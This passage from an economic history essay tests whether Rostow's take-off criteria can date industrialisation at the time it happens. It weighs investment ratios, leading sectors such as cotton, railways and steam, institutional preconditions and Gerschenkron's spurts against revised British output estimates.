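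The support is weaker than it looks. The ranking used four measures of development, including whether gross investment in 1955 had reached 15% of national product. All the countries in the bottom group were below that level, so Deaver was looking for large proportional increases among countries that were in the group partly because they invested little. Doubling is far easier from a low base. For example, South Korea's rate rose from 7.3% at the start of its series to 20.2% in 1966, while Norway, which averaged nearly 29%, could hardly have doubled its rate.

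The three doublings in the richest group were in Switzerland, Luxembourg and Japan, none of which was starting to industrialise. Japan's investment rate went from 16.2% in 1950 to 31.4% in 1966, about seventy years after Rostow's date for its take-off. If doubling were the only test, three of the eight take-offs it identified would have been false.

Deaver did not test whether growth sped up in the countries where investment doubled, which is what a user of the criterion would most want to know. Of the five countries that qualified, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand (the only one from the second group) grew fast for decades, while the Philippines and Nigeria fell far behind them. An economist in 1966 could not have told from the investment figures which three would succeed.

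The test also gave little support to the take-offs that Rostow had tried to identify as they happened. It left out India for lack of adequate data, and China was not in the ranking. Turkey's fitted investment rate rose by 37% over twenty years, and Argentina's fell by 6%. Rostow required only the net rate to double, which is easier than doubling the gross rate used here, so Turkey might have come closer on net figures, but Argentina's rate would still have fallen.

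### Rostow's reply

In his introduction to the conference papers, *The Economics of Take-Off into Sustained Growth*, Rostow (1963) argued that higher investment is at least as much a result of growth as a cause. He later wished he had put this point at the beginning of his theory. It answers the charge of capital fundamentalism quite well, but it also means that the investment rate cannot show early on that a take-off has begun, because some of the growth has to come first.

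Solow, who was at Konstanz, asked Rostow to specify the starting conditions of a take-off, the rules by which people behave during it, and the quantities that determine its path. Rostow replied that the problem might in one sense be insoluble, since growth depends on social and political changes as well as economic ones. His partial answer, which he repeated in his 1984 memoir, was that a take-off needs a minimum amount of social overhead capital, such as transport, and needs businesses to start using new techniques in the leading sectors and the industries connected to them. How fast output per head then rises depends partly on how quickly entrepreneurs close the gap between the techniques in use and the best ones available.

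This is a more believable account of growth than the 5% and 10% rule, but it is much harder to use for dating. Rostow did not say how much overhead capital was enough, or how widely businesses had to adopt the new techniques. Solow had told historians who wanted to use models of several industries that they would first have to estimate the models' parameters. Rostow thought growth was too important to simplify to fit economists' existing tools. He may have been right, but without such estimates two historians could accept his whole theory and still disagree about when a take-off began.

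By 1984 he wanted to judge how modern an economy was by how much of the world's available technology it had absorbed, not by its income per head. He objected to a classification that grouped India and China, which had some sophisticated industries, with Mali and Haiti, or Libya with France. By his measure, a country could be well into its take-off while still poor.

Rostow may have placed several take-offs in roughly the right decades, even though investment rates did not double in them. Kuznets later decided that the start of modern growth could be dated after all, and he gave dates for eight countries that Rostow considered quite consistent with his own.

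## Can one fast-growing industry mark the start?

If leading industries grow before national investment rises, as Rostow came to argue, their growth should give an earlier date for the take-off. An industry can also be easier to track than a whole economy. British customs officers were recording raw cotton imports in the 1780s, long before any government compiled national accounts.

### How a leading sector works

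Besides growing and reinvesting its profits, a leading sector helps other industries in two ways. Its orders for machines, fuel and materials make its suppliers grow, which economists call backward linkage. Its product also gets cheaper or better, which lowers costs for the firms that use it (forward linkage).

In *Some General Reflections on Capital Formation and Economic Growth*, Rostow (1955) gave examples of how such a sector begins and how it affects other industries. It may start from a new technique, as in the early British textile factories, from a political decision, as in the armaments boom after 1945, or from a taste that people can newly afford, as in American suburban housing. The suburbs increased demand for cars and commercial buildings. Skills also carried over between industries. Textile engineering firms moved into making locomotives, and a steel industry that had grown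 by making rails moved easily into machine tools.

Fast growth alone does not make an industry a leading sector. A foreign-owned mine can double its output every five years but have little effect on the rest of the economy if it imports its machinery, exports its ore and sends its profits abroad. Even cotton was a mixed case, because Britain grew none and much of the mills' spending went to planters overseas. Rostow also linked British lending abroad in the 1830s largely to new cotton land in the American South.

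### Share times growth

An industry's direct contribution to national growth is its share of national output multiplied by its own growth rate. An industry that produces 1% of output and grows by 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth. The share has to be measured by value added, meaning sales minus purchased materials. Otherwise the British cotton industry's share would include the value of raw cotton that enslaved Americans had grown.

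Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth* (1962), estimated that cotton produced 4 to 5% of British national income in 1802 and 7 to 8% in 1812. Cotton's share around 1780 was probably below 1%. The table combines these shares with growth rates from Nicholas Crafts's 1985 book on the Industrial Revolution. It uses the midpoint of each range and, for 1780, the upper figure of 1%.

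| Period | Cotton's share at or near the start, % | Growth of cotton output, % a year | Contribution to national growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–90 | 1 | 12.8 | 0.13 |
| 1801–11 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| 1811–21 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.42 |

Cotton grew fastest in the 1780s, when Rostow's British take-off begins, but it contributed three times as much to national growth in the 1810s. Total output grew by about 1.7% a year between 1780 and 1831, and cotton directly supplied perhaps a thirteenth of that in the 1780s and a quarter in the 1810s. The 1780s contribution, about 0.13 percentage points a year, assumes that cotton made up 1% of national output. That share was rising quickly, and using 2% instead would double the contribution to 0.26 points. Assuming that each pound of growth in cotton caused another pound elsewhere would double it again, but only to about half a point.

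Any industry that starts small takes time to add much to economic growth. Suppose one begins with 0.5% of output and grows by 10% a year in an economy growing by 2%. At first it adds 0.05 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. If relative prices stay the same, it needs about forty years to reach 10% of output, when it adds a full point. Few industries grow by 10% a year for that long. Rostow thought they slow down partly because further innovation of the same kind brings diminishing returns. An industry's prices also usually fall as it grows, which holds down its share of output even while its production rises quickly.

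Multiplying share by growth can also overstate an industry's importance. If nobody had built cotton mills, the spinners would have found other work within fifty years, and the money would have been invested elsewhere. To estimate how much an economy gained from an industry, one has to estimate what people would have done without it.

### American railways

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel calculated how much more Americans would have spent in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places by river, canal and wagon instead of by rail. This extra cost is the social saving of the railways.

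Fogel started with farm products shipped from the Midwest to the East and South. Boats were cheaper than trains, so railways saved nothing on freight rates alone. He then added the costs of water transport that the rates left out, such as lost cargo, transfers between boats and wagons, and the extra stocks that merchants would have held because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. With these included, railways saved about 0.6% of gross national product (GNP) on these shipments. He thought the saving on all freight was below 5%. American output was growing by roughly 4% a year, so on his estimate the United States without railways would have reached its 1890 output a little over a year late.

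Fogel meant this as an upper limit, because shippers facing higher costs would have sent fewer goods or moved production closer to their customers. But he assumed that boats could have carried far more traffic at the same rates, which his critics doubted.

Albert Fishlow made a similar estimate for 1859, including passengers, in *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-bellum Economy* (1965). He put the saving at about 4% of GNP, a lot for a network much smaller than the one Fogel studied. Spread over the three decades since the first lines opened, that is about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year. Even if the whole saving had come during Rostow's American take-off of 1843–60, it would have added less than a quarter of a point a year.

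Fishlow also disputed the order of events. He found that railway companies in the Midwest mostly built through land that farmers had already settled, so the growth of farming was drawing the railways in as well as following them. In a review of the Konstanz conference volume, which Deaver summarises, he went through Rostow's supposed backward linkages and found most of them weak:

- American firms could make locomotives early because machinery makers already existed to serve textile mills and steamboats. Nearly all the locomotive builders grew out of such firms.
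- When pig iron output first expanded rapidly, in the 1840s, rails took an insignificant part of it.
- Railways needed little coal, because locomotives still burned wood.

The point about locomotives fits Rostow's own remark that textile engineers moved into making them. It supports his idea that one leading sector prepares the next, but weakens his claim that railways started American industrialisation. Fishlow thought the railways' repair shops mattered more than their orders for iron, because the shops trained mechanics all over the country. He gave the most weight to cheaper transport, which encouraged farming to expand in the 1850s. The choice between these effects also affects the date, because a railway buys its rails before it opens, but farmers gain from it only afterwards, and many must clear new land first.

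Fishlow found two theories in Rostow, one about particular industries and one about national totals. He thought the first was much more useful, and he praised Rostow for making productivity central. But Rostow had not explained when each theory applied, and the one about industries assumed that resources would be available for them. Fishlow also objected that the orderly sequence of stages left out economies that had got far into the transition and then failed, including several in Latin America. Those economies would be the most useful to study for learning how often a promising industry fails to start a take-off.

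### Steam

Steam is a harder test for the criterion because people used it in mines, mills, trains and ships. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker. A general purpose technology has many uses, has much room for improvement at first, and makes other innovations more valuable.

His method adds two effects. The contribution of extra equipment is the growth of steam capital per worker multiplied by the share of national income that this capital earned. The contribution of better technology is productivity growth in providing steam power or transport multiplied by that activity's share of output. For railways in 1850–70, capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and earned 2.1% of GDP, so extra equipment contributed 0.12 percentage points a year. Railway productivity grew by 3.5% a year and the sector accounted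 for 4% of output, so better technology contributed another 0.14.

Crafts measured the gain from better stationary steam engines by their social saving. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the lower cost saved it nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over the forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

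The table gives his results in percentage points a year. The last column, calculated from his figures, leaves out the extra equipment. Fogel had argued for leaving it out, reasoning that investors would otherwise have put the same money into something else at a normal return.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total | Total without extra equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
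| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, and that the effect peaked about a hundred years after the patent. From 1800 to 1830, steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. That raised output per worker by only 0.6% over the thirty years, and the records for that period are not nearly good enough to detect it.

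Steam's first visible effect comes in 1830–50, but most of it is investment in railways. By Fogel's rule, steam hardly mattered until after 1850. Two economists with the same data could therefore date its arrival twenty years apart, depending on whether they count that investment.

Fast growth doesn't help much in choosing a date either. British steam power rose from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830, growing about 5% a year throughout. In 1830 it had only just caught up with water power and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Early engines burned so much coal that water remained cheaper for many mills. A typical engine before Watt used about 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, Watt's used 12.5 lb, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used 5 lb. In Manchester the price of steam power barely changed between 1800 and the late 1830s.

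Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. The engines became economic for textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The length of the delay before steam's main effect therefore depends partly on which engine it is measured from. The delay was nearly 140 years from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and roughly half as long from the Cornish engines as from Watt's patent.

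Crafts rightly concluded that steam never dominated British growth, but its contribution in 1850–70 was large for a single technology. His growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam contributed 0.41 percentage points a year in 1850–70, roughly a third of that rate. Before 1830, its share of growth in output per worker was at most about a twentieth.

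### Electricity and computers

The economic historian Paul David found a similar but shorter delay for electricity. The first commercial generating stations opened in the early 1880s, and American productivity gained most in the 1920s, about 40 years later. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

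David thought that how factories used the motors mattered as much as how many they had. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a sound factory to get one. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) makes the same point about steam, which required moving workers into factories, and about computers, which required firms to reorganise their administration.

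Computers show that a technology can already matter while national productivity growth is slow. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". But in the estimates that Crafts uses for comparison, information and communications technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That was half of the total of 1.36, and more than steam ever contributed in Britain. Solow was right that total growth was slow, but that was because everything else contributed so little.

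Part of the difference between computers and steam comes from how American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality. Crafts thinks the adjustment added slightly under 0.1 points to the contribution from extra equipment and a similar amount to the contribution from productivity. Without it, computers would still have contributed nearly half a point.

### Spillovers and regions

Some economists think these methods miss much of what a new technology does. Growth accounting measures a technology's contribution as the income its owners earn plus productivity gains in making or supplying it. It does not separately identify spillovers, which are gains that other firms receive without paying. Crafts says his estimates leave out spillovers and do not answer the harder question of how much slower growth would have been without steam.

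Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that the Corliss steam engine, an efficient and steady American design, helped industry and cities grow together in the late nineteenth century. Water power was cheap, but it tied factories to places with suitable rivers. With steam, owners could build in towns, near workers, suppliers and customers, and could run larger plants. Counting only the savings from cheaper power would leave out most of these benefits.

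Crafts accepts that spillovers from steam may have been substantial after 1850, but he doubts that they were large before then. Birmingham and Manchester had already grown into industrial centres with the help of canals, and inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Counting spillovers would probably make steam's contribution larger, but it would also place a larger share of it after 1850.

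The regional objection matters more for dating. If a region with 5% of national output goes from growing by 1% a year to growing by 5%, national growth rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Lancashire could go through an industrial revolution decades before it was detectable in British totals. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all British steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

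Crafts also estimates steam's effect on industry alone, which is larger but comes no earlier. Additional steam engines contributed 0.09 percentage points a year to the growth of industrial output per worker in 1800–30, 0.18 in 1830–70 and 0.39 in 1870–1910. The working-paper version a year earlier, Crafts (2003), put these contributions at roughly half that size, but the largest was still in the last period.

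Some estimates based on regional evidence put the effect of American railways well above Fogel's figure. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck compared the value of farmland in counties with better and worse access to markets. In a 2016 paper, they estimated that American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60% less without railways, a yearly loss of about 3% of GNP. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied manufacturing and put the loss of national productivity at roughly a quarter. Their estimate is higher because they allow for labour and capital being stuck in less productive uses, so cheaper transport did more than save on freight. If they are right, Fogel's ceiling of 5% was far too low. However, both estimates measure the size of the effect by 1890, not when it began.

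### Three dates for each industry

Dating a take-off by its leading industry can mean using the date of an invention, of its rapid spread, or of its effect on the whole economy. The table gives approximate dates for the cases above.

| Industry or technology | Invention or first commercial use | Rapid spread | Largest effect on national growth | Years from first date to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
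| Cotton spinning, Britain | 1769 (Arkwright's water frame) | 1780s | 1810s or later | 40 or more |
| Steam, Britain | 1769 (Watt's patent) | after 1830 | 1850–70 | 80–100 |
| Railways, Britain | 1830 (Liverpool and Manchester line) | 1840s | 1850–70 | 20–40 |
| Electric power, United States | early 1880s | 1900–20 | 1920s | about 40 |

Rostow dates the take-offs in Britain and the United States by the rapid spread of an industry. His British take-off starts as cotton output begins its fastest decade, and his American one starts with the railway building of the 1840s. Rapid spread is the most practical of the three choices because people can measure it while it is happening. Patents are easy to date, but most lead to nothing, and an effect on national growth takes decades to appear.

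Observers at the time cannot tell early on whether a fast-growing industry will lead wider economic growth. A London merchant in 1790 could have seen from the customs records that cotton was growing by more than 10% a year. But cotton was only a few per cent of the economy, and to identify it as a leading industry he would have had to guess that it would keep growing at around 5% or more a year for another forty years.

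## Are institutional and qualitative descriptions a better guide than ratios?

Rostow thought that a fast-growing industry would lead the wider economy only in a society that was ready for it. His preconditions and his third condition, the political and social framework, describe that readiness. If people could recognise this readiness at the time, they would know which industrial booms to take seriously decades before the output figures were conclusive.

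### Recognising the preconditions

Rostow's preconditions required changes in behaviour as well as progress in transport, farming and imports. Farmers had to accept new techniques and respond to wider markets. A new group of industrial entrepreneurs had to exist and be free to operate. Above all, a national government had to keep order and take some direct responsibility for transport and trade policy.

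Historians can count miles of canal, but Rostow never said how many were enough, and it is even harder to measure how willing farmers were or how capable a government was. Finch (1965) noted in *W.W. Rostow's Theory of Economic Growth* that Rostow dated the three later stages for many countries but did not date the preconditions for any. The table shows how much the dating of Britain's preconditions could vary, using milestones that a historian might reasonably choose.

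| Precondition | Early reading | Late reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1750s, rapid spread of turnpike roads | 1790s, canal boom |
| Farming | by 1700, higher output per farm worker | 1760–1820, enclosure of common land by Act of Parliament |
| Imports | after 1660, growth of colonial trade | 1780s, surge in raw cotton imports |
| Government | 1688, political and religious settlement | 1707, union with Scotland |
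| Entrepreneurs | 1689, toleration of Protestant dissenters | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford |

A country is ready only when it has met the last of its preconditions. Britain was ready in the 1750s on the early readings, but only in about 1820 on the late ones, well after Rostow's take-off had finished. The start of the preconditions stage is vaguer still. The historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg, whose criticism Deaver summarises, thought that on Rostow's criteria it could have begun in Western Europe with the Crusades, or around 1600, or in the mid-eighteenth century.

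Rostow's third condition requires the "existence or quick emergence" of a framework that keeps growth going. As Finch pointed out, the framework may be in place before the take-off begins, in which case it is hard to distinguish from the preconditions. Rostow accepted both cases, but only a quick emergence could provide a date for the take-off.

### Did the preconditions come first?

In a 1961 review of Rostow's book, Habakkuk argued that several of the preconditions came too late to count as preconditions. The main changes in English transport and agriculture took place during the period of accelerated growth. In Russia, the changes in farming came late in the decade after the take-off began, and in China they were still happening in the middle of the take-off that Rostow dated from 1952. In a passage that Finch quotes, Habakkuk wrote that such changes were often "part of the acceleration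 which needs to be explained".

England is a weaker example than Habakkuk supposed. Output per farm worker had been rising since the seventeenth century, and most of the main roads were turnpikes by about 1770, so at least some of the change came before the take-off. But Rostow had already largely given up the claim that the changes in society come first when he wrote that they could be "prior or concurrent". A change that arrives during a take-off may still be necessary for it, but it gives no advance warning.

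Growth can also produce its own preconditions. Finch asked why an expanding industry should not bring about the transport it lacks. British cotton did something like that. Merchants promoted the Liverpool and Manchester Railway because they found the canals slow and expensive. The railway opened in 1830, after cotton had been growing quickly for fifty years.

Finch thought that the vague wording of the preconditions also led to circular reasoning. Nobody can measure whether a government is capable enough, so historians infer from the take-off that followed that it was. This is a serious objection to the political preconditions, but it matters much less for canals, which people could count before anyone knew whether a take-off would follow.

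Habakkuk also objected that historians can identify take-offs with confidence only in retrospect. His example was Turkey. Rostow dated its take-off from 1937, but admitted in a footnote almost 25 years later that its success remained to be seen. Habakkuk was right, but his objection applies to every criterion for lasting growth.

### Gradual change and sudden reform

Everett Hagen, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that Rostow had divided a continuous process into stages. Rostow listed an effective national government among the preconditions for take-off and a favourable political framework as part of the take-off itself, but he described both so ambiguously that Hagen found it nearly impossible to say when a country had satisfied either. According to Deaver, Hagen concluded from studies of individual countries that institutions had improved gradually, as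 the groups interested in new kinds of business gained money and influence. Growth had also risen gradually, without any particular institution having to come first. Hagen doubted that even an effective national government was necessary.

German history supports him. Rostow called a centralised national state "almost universally, a necessary condition" and dated the German take-off from 1850, but Germany had no national government until 1871. Before then, Prussia and the other states had built railways and formed a customs union, which together did much of what Rostow expected of a national government. Germany met the condition in 1834 if a customs union is enough, but otherwise took off without meeting it.

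Some reforms are sudden enough to date exactly, but the time between reform and take-off varies widely. Japan's new government took power in 1868, ten years before Rostow's date for the country's take-off. Russia freed its serfs 29 years before its take-off, and Prussia began to free its serfs 43 years before Germany's. The Ottoman Empire started a large programme of legal and administrative reform in 1839 and had still not taken off when it collapsed after the First World War. People who lived through one of these reforms had good reason to expect economic change, but they could not have known whether take-off was ten years away or forty, or whether it would happen at all.

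Rostow explained such delays by arguing that humiliation by a more advanced power often brought nationalists into office, who were then tempted to pursue old quarrels abroad or fight regional rivals at home. He mentioned a suggestion by Lawrence Barss, who was studying Japan, Turkey and India, that the political change has two steps. In the first, leaders want the benefits of modern nationhood but are too attached to the old society to do what growth requires. In the second, a leadership takes over that "at last, means business". This describes many governments well, but people can usually tell the two kinds of leader apart only by what they go on to do.

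Later research gives Hagen some support. In a 2004 paper, Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies, many of them chosen by dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards. If that is the usual order, using good institutions to date a take-off will put the date too late.

### Would two historians agree?

In his 1960 book, Rostow claimed that every society could be placed in one of his five stages. Bauer and Wilson replied that he had offered no specific criteria for defining or dating the stages, so he could classify historical periods practically at will. They complained that this let him treat eighteenth-century Britain as a traditional society and India in the 1950s as two stages ahead of it.

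That comparison is less absurd than they thought, because Rostow's stages describe techniques and institutions more than income, and India in the 1950s had railways and steelworks that Britain in 1750 did not. But their general complaint is justified. Alec Cairncross, another reviewer, asked which of Rostow's criteria other historians could use to confirm his dates, and for most countries it is hard to name one.

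Bauer and Wilson also objected to how Rostow handled awkward cases. He sometimes attributed progress to a few key variables, and sometimes added other influences that he left unspecified or that depended on local circumstances. Nobody can refute a theory that allows enough of these additions, but for the same reason it explains nothing. A similar problem affects dating, because a historian who finds a precondition missing can always decide that something else took its place.

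### Gerschenkron's great spurt

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, centred his theory on how countries replace the preconditions they lack. In a 1951 essay he argued that countries which industrialised late did not need to repeat what Britain had done. British industry could rely on the market. Germany had less capital, so large banks collected savings and lent them to industry. Russia was too backward for banks to do this, so the state took over their role, most visibly by building railways in the 1890s.

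Fishlow's (2003) review essay on Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* explains why backwardness could help a country industrialize. The contrast between stagnation at home and success abroad created political tension, which led people to invent institutions to replace the missing preconditions. The more backward the country, the more its government had to intervene, and the more harshly it held down consumption to pay for investment.

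If Gerschenkron was right, no fixed list of preconditions can date a take-off. Rostow's list includes modernised farming, so someone using it might have dated Russia's take-off no earlier than 1906, when peasants became free to leave their village communes. But Russian industry had already grown by about 8% a year in the 1890s. The list could be made to fit Russia by counting the finance ministry as an entrepreneur and taxes as a source of savings, but then almost any country that grew would qualify.

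Gerschenkron's marker was the great spurt, a sudden jump in the growth of industrial output that lasts a decade or more. He expected the most backward countries to have the sharpest spurts, with bigger factories and more emphasis on machinery and materials than on consumer goods. The spurt is therefore partly a ratio and partly a description. Unlike Rostow's investment rate, it requires no estimate of depreciation, and it can appear long before national output speeds up.

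Gerschenkron calculated an index of Italian industrial output to look for a spurt there.

| Period | Growth of Italian industrial output, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1881–88 | 4.6 |
| 1888–96 | 0.3 |
| 1896–1908 | 6.7 |
| 1908–13 | 2.4 |

He dated the Italian spurt to 1896–1908. The choice was easy with all the figures in front of him. An Italian economist in 1888 would have seen seven years of fast growth and could well have announced a spurt just before eight years of near-stagnation. In 1900 the same economist would have had only four good years as evidence. Stefano Fenoaltea later rebuilt the Italian series and found no unique spurt. He attributed the upswing after 1896 largely to an international investment cycle that had produced a similar boom in the 1880s.

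The growth rate of industry also depends on the prices used to add up different goods. Fishlow recalls that Gerschenkron showed, in a 1951 study of Soviet machinery, that official growth rates were too high because the statisticians had valued everything at the prices of 1926–27, when machines were scarce and expensive.

Suppose, for example, that a country makes 10 machines at £10 each and £100 worth of cloth. Ten years later it makes 40 machines, which now cost £4 each, and £110 worth of cloth at an unchanged price. At the old prices its output has risen from £200 to £510, or 9.8% a year. At the new prices it has risen from £140 to £270, or 6.8% a year. A historian who required 8% annual growth for a spurt would find one using the old prices but not the new ones.

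Other researchers have used the dates of spurts to test the rest of the theory. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking*, reports that the economist Barsby measured a country's backwardness by how late its spurt came. For six countries, the resulting ranking was very close to one based on income per head and the share of workers in farming. Good adopted Barsby's spurt dates for those countries and used Rostow's take-off dates for England and Belgium, treating the two markers as roughly equivalent. The agreement between the rankings is some evidence that the spurt dates are meaningful. But backwardness cannot explain when a spurt happened if it is measured by the date of that spurt.

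Gerschenkron studied one failed spurt, in Austria, but failures were never central to his theory, according to Fishlow. The theory therefore offers little help in judging whether a fast-growing industrial sector will keep growing. In *Austria-Hungary*, Good writes that much of the research the theory inspired was highly critical, although no alternative had replaced it after a quarter of a century.

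### What people at the time saw

Britain had no national accounts in the eighteenth century, so everyone who wrote about its economy had to rely on description. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, five years after Arkwright built his mill at Cromford. His example of efficient production was a small pin workshop, and the three great improvements he listed in woollen manufacture, including the spinning wheel, were all old. Smith knew the country had become richer, but he thought such progress was often too gradual for people to notice. He remarked that five years seldom passed without a book or pamphlet in which the author claimed to prove that Britain's wealth was declining.

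People at the time disagreed even about whether the population was growing. In 1780 Richard Price, a leading authority on life insurance, argued that the population of England had fallen by nearly a quarter since 1688. Modern estimates show that it had risen by about two fifths. Parliament did not hold a census until 1801.

Malthus, writing in 1798, saw that commerce and manufacturing had advanced quickly, but he argued that the labouring poor had gained little because the supply of food had grown slowly. He was largely right about wages. Charles Feinstein later estimated that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. But Malthus wrongly expected population growth to keep wages down permanently.

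David Ricardo published his *Principles* in 1817, 34 years after Rostow's date for the start of the take-off. He expected farmers to farm worse and worse land, which would raise food prices and reduce profits until investment stopped. Better machinery and farming could delay this, but he did not expect them to prevent it. Neither he nor Malthus recognised that growth in output per person had become lasting.

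Some less theoretical writers were more impressed. Patrick Colquhoun, a Glasgow merchant who became a London magistrate, wrote in 1814 that the speed of progress in British manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". He credited steam engines and textile machinery. Thirty years before his book was 1784, within a year of Rostow's date.

The phrase "industrial revolution" came into use slowly. Its earliest recorded use is in a 1799 letter by Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat, who reported that such a revolution had begun in France. Rostow dated the French take-off from 1830, about three decades later. Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to Britain in 1837, as did Friedrich Engels in 1845. It became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884. Toynbee dated the revolution from 1760.

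Colquhoun and Otto both believed they were living through an industrial transformation. We can't judge which of them was right by how confident they were, and the same applies to statements by AI researchers and executives today.

### The case for description

Observers can describe a new kind of production while it is still too small to affect national totals. By 1790, visitors to Lancashire or Derbyshire could see hundreds of people working fixed hours at machines driven by a single water wheel, and could tell that this was a new way of organising work.

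Qualitative evidence can also explain why some investment booms fail. Ismail, who ruled Egypt from 1863 to 1879, borrowed heavily abroad to build railways, canals and sugar factories. Judged by investment alone, Egypt might have looked to be taking off. But he depended on foreign lenders and on exports of cotton, whose price fell after the American Civil War. Egypt suspended payments on its debt in 1876, and Britain occupied the country six years later. There was reason to doubt the boom for anyone who asked how Egypt would repay the loans if cotton became cheaper.

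Such reasons are easy to find after a failure. Argentina in 1913 is a fairer test, because it would have done well on Rostow's list of preconditions. It had one of the longest railway networks in the world, productive farms, plenty of foreign exchange and an established national government. Someone using the list would have predicted lasting growth more confidently for Argentina than for Japan in 1878, and would have been wrong.

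### Ratios and descriptions on the four tests

Ratios are in principle easier to measure than qualitative descriptions, but the difference is smaller for early periods. British investment rates before 1800 rest on rough estimates, while Acts of Parliament and factory openings have exact dates. Descriptions that involve a matter of degree, such as an "effective" government, are harder to apply consistently. Scoring can help. Irma Adelman and Cynthia Taft Morris, for example, graded 74 developing countries on 41 social, political and economic indicators in a 1967 book. But someone still has to decide what earns a high grade, and a researcher who knows which countries grew may grade them more generously.

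Neither ratios nor institutional and qualitative descriptions reliably separate take-offs from failed spurts. Requiring a country to pass on both would have eliminated some false alarms, such as Canada in the 1880s, which invested a lot but in Rostow's view had not yet met the preconditions for take-off. It would not have eliminated Argentina, which passed on both, and it would have excluded countries that industrialised by an unusual route, such as France, where investment was low, or Germany before it had a national government.

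Two people are somewhat more likely to agree on a date if they use ratios than if they use qualitative descriptions. Small errors in the figures leave the British investment date uncertain by about forty years, while reasonable readings of the British preconditions give dates about seventy years apart. More usefully, economists who disagree about a ratio can identify the disputed figure and look for better records. Disagreements about whether a government was serious about economic development are much harder to settle.

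The clearest advantage of qualitative descriptions over ratios is that they can identify a change sooner. Colquhoun noticed the change in British manufacturing about fifty years before net investment reached 10%. But he was describing only manufacturing, and he could not have known how much faster Britain's national output was growing or whether that growth would last. Historians have revised their answers to those questions several times.

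## When did British growth speed up, on revised output figures?

In Deane and Cole's 1962 national accounts, British output began to grow faster in the 1780s, close to Rostow's date of 1783, and was growing by about 3% a year by the early nineteenth century. In the 1980s Crafts and Knick Harley re-examined the records and found much slower growth than Deane and Cole had. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1870, covering England up to 1700 and Great Britain after that.

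The table compares the growth of output per head, in % a year.

| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts | Broadberry and colleagues (fitted trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 1760–80 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 1801–31 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The middle column comes from Crafts's 1985 book. *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992) changed his national totals only slightly. The last column averages the straight-line trends that *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fitted to Broadberry's figures. The fitted line has a single slope from 1707 to 1822, so this column could not show a change in the 1780s even if there was one.

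A historian who dates the speed-up from the first period in which output per head grew by more than 1% a year would place it in 1780–1801 on Deane and Cole's figures, some time after 1831 on Crafts's, and in 1822 on the fitted trend.

The revision also raised estimates of how rich Britain was in the eighteenth century. On Deane and Cole's figures, output per head doubled between 1780 and 1831, while on Crafts's it rose by about a quarter. But historians have hardly changed their estimates of the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, as the historian E. A. Wrigley points out in his lecture *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. If Britain grew more slowly but ended up equally rich, it must have been about 60% richer in 1780 than Deane and Cole's figures implied. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) found the same pattern in industry. Industrial output grew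 about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied, so it was nearly twice as large in the mid-eighteenth century as people had thought. Some of the growth that historians had dated to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

### How much should cotton count?

An index of industrial output is a weighted average, so a historian has to choose a weight for each industry as well as estimate its growth. In a hypothetical country with only two industries, cotton and leather, both grow by 1% a year until 1770. After that, leather still grows by 1% a year, but cotton grows by 8%. The table gives the growth of total industrial output, in % a year, for two sets of weights.

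| Decade | Cotton 2% of output in 1770 | Cotton 10% of output in 1770 |
|---|---|---|
| 1770s | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1780s | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 1790s | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1800s | 2.2 | 4.7 |

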